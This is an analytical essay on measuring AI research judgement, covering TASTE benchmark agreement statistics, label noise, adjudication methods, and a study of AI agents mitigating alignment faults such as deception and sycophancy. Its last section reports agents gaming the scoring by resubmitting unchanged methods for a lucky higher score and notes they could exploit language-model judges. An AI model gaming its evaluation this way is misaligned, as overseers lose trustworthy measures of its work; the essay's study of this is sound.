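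The 17-point gap is also imprecisely estimated. If the errors in the two percentages are independent, its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 30 points. The model is very probably worse than another researcher at matching these labels, but the data do not quite establish that the gap exceeds the Texas limit of 5.25 points. It would take about 500 pairs to show that a model as good as the researchers was within that limit.

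Nor does the exercise show how often anyone is right. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability $r$. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$r^2+(1-r)^2,$$

and agreement of 77% implies that $r$ is about 87%. Even a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels, and a judge who matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Noise in the labels therefore hides some of the model's ability, but it doesn't explain most of the gap. Fable 5 matched only 64% of the labels even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label.

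This calculation fails if the researchers share a mistaken taste. They would then agree with one another for bad reasons, and a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

### Objections to expert preference as the standard

Commenters on a LessWrong forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and one doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, since misreading caused about a sixth of the disagreements that came up in discussion.

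Another commenter pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated conversation, but conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

A more basic objection is that a model can learn to predict experts without learning to judge research. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier scores, the models often relied on the researchers' personal quirks. One model wrote that a particular researcher marked down ideas that depended heavily on synthetic data. With examples and the rubric, Kimi K3 reached 66%, the highest of the five models in the main comparison. Because one researcher supplied 38 of the labels, a model could improve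 its predictions a lot by learning that person's habits, much as an essay-scoring engine can improve its predictions by counting words.

Baig and colleagues defend the standard on practical grounds. They argue that a model that predicts experts' judgements well could replace some of the feedback researchers now give each other, whether or not the experts are right. This is a good argument for routine feedback, but it is much weaker for ideas that experts tend to misjudge, because a model that copied the experts would repeat their mistakes.

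*SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with two sets of labels, one derived from submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and one from experts who read only the proposals. The models were too optimistic by either standard. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, recognised all the proposals that the experts considered sound but only 5% of those they considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it recognised to 56% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74%.

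### Adjudication without a reliable expert

In test scoring, adjudication ends when an expert gives a verdict. This already works less well in Texas for answers that are hard for the engine to score, because readers agree on them less often. With research proposals, the expert's verdict may be little better than the one it replaces. A judge that abstains when uncertain would not solve the problem, because someone else would still have to decide those cases.

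The simplest remedy is to use more readers. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on design and branding, requires each label to come from a panel of at least three experts with at least 60% agreement. If agreement means the share of experts who chose the most popular option, a panel of three choosing between two options always passes, because at least two of the three, or 67%, must agree.

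Adding readers improves accuracy only slowly when each one is unreliable. Under the assumptions above, the 53% agreement before discussion implies that a researcher picks the better proposal 62% of the time. A majority vote would then be right 68% of the time with three readers and 78% with nine. The gain is smaller if the readers share a bias.

Discussion might improve agreement among researchers more than averaging their scores does, but the evidence is thin. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement with the other pair was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Simply averaging the scores of two discussion partners gave 57%. Each figure rests on 44 to 70 comparisons, so the differences could be due to chance. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before.

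Written reasons are useful because they show what kind of disagreement needs settling. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of this table adds a possible remedy for each cause.

| Main cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading or confusing text | 23% | A second reading or a clearer text |
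| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer its question | 5% | A clearer rubric |
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% | An experiment |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| Other | 19% | Depends on the case |

More than a third of the disagreements could be settled this way with little effort. But about a fifth were over priorities, which experts can't resolve by knowing more. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal as a simple first step, while their partner thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reasons, and they agreed to disagree.

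Breaking the question into parts can separate what people can check from what they have to decide. When the team asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.36 to 0.51. The models' answers about importance correlated with the labels at only 0.07 to 0.23, although their overall preferences closely followed those answers. A reviewer can check novelty against the literature, but judging importance usually requires a forecast.

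Later outcomes can also serve as the reference. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, which requires no expert labels but favours methods that many other papers can reuse. Other studies that Baig and colleagues cite use acceptance for publication or the results of the proposed experiments.

Collecting outcomes takes a lot of time and labor. A Fellows project takes two people four months, so carrying out all 50 proposals in TASTE would take 400 person-months. Outcomes are also available only for proposals that someone chose to pursue. To learn whether reviewers reject good ideas, a funder would have to support a few randomly chosen rejected proposals, much as a testing agency audits a random sample of the answers that its engine scored with high confidence.

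### Alignment failures with a measurable outcome

Some safety research gives an answer within the hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then measured the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, with a perfect score of 1, it calculated

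$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

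For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which inflates it.

When outcomes can be measured, nobody has to agree beforehand on which idea is better. A bad choice wastes half an hour of computing instead of four months of work. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Good judgement about proposals matters most when trying them takes a lot of time or work, but in those cases there are too few outcomes to check that judgement.

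People still have to choose the benchmarks and watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, 26 of them because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Some benchmarks also rely on language-model judges, whose errors the agents could learn to exploit.

If a fault has no benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues propose software that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test for it. Researchers would then have to decide whether the test captured what worried them about the examples, and they might disagree about that as much as they do about proposals.
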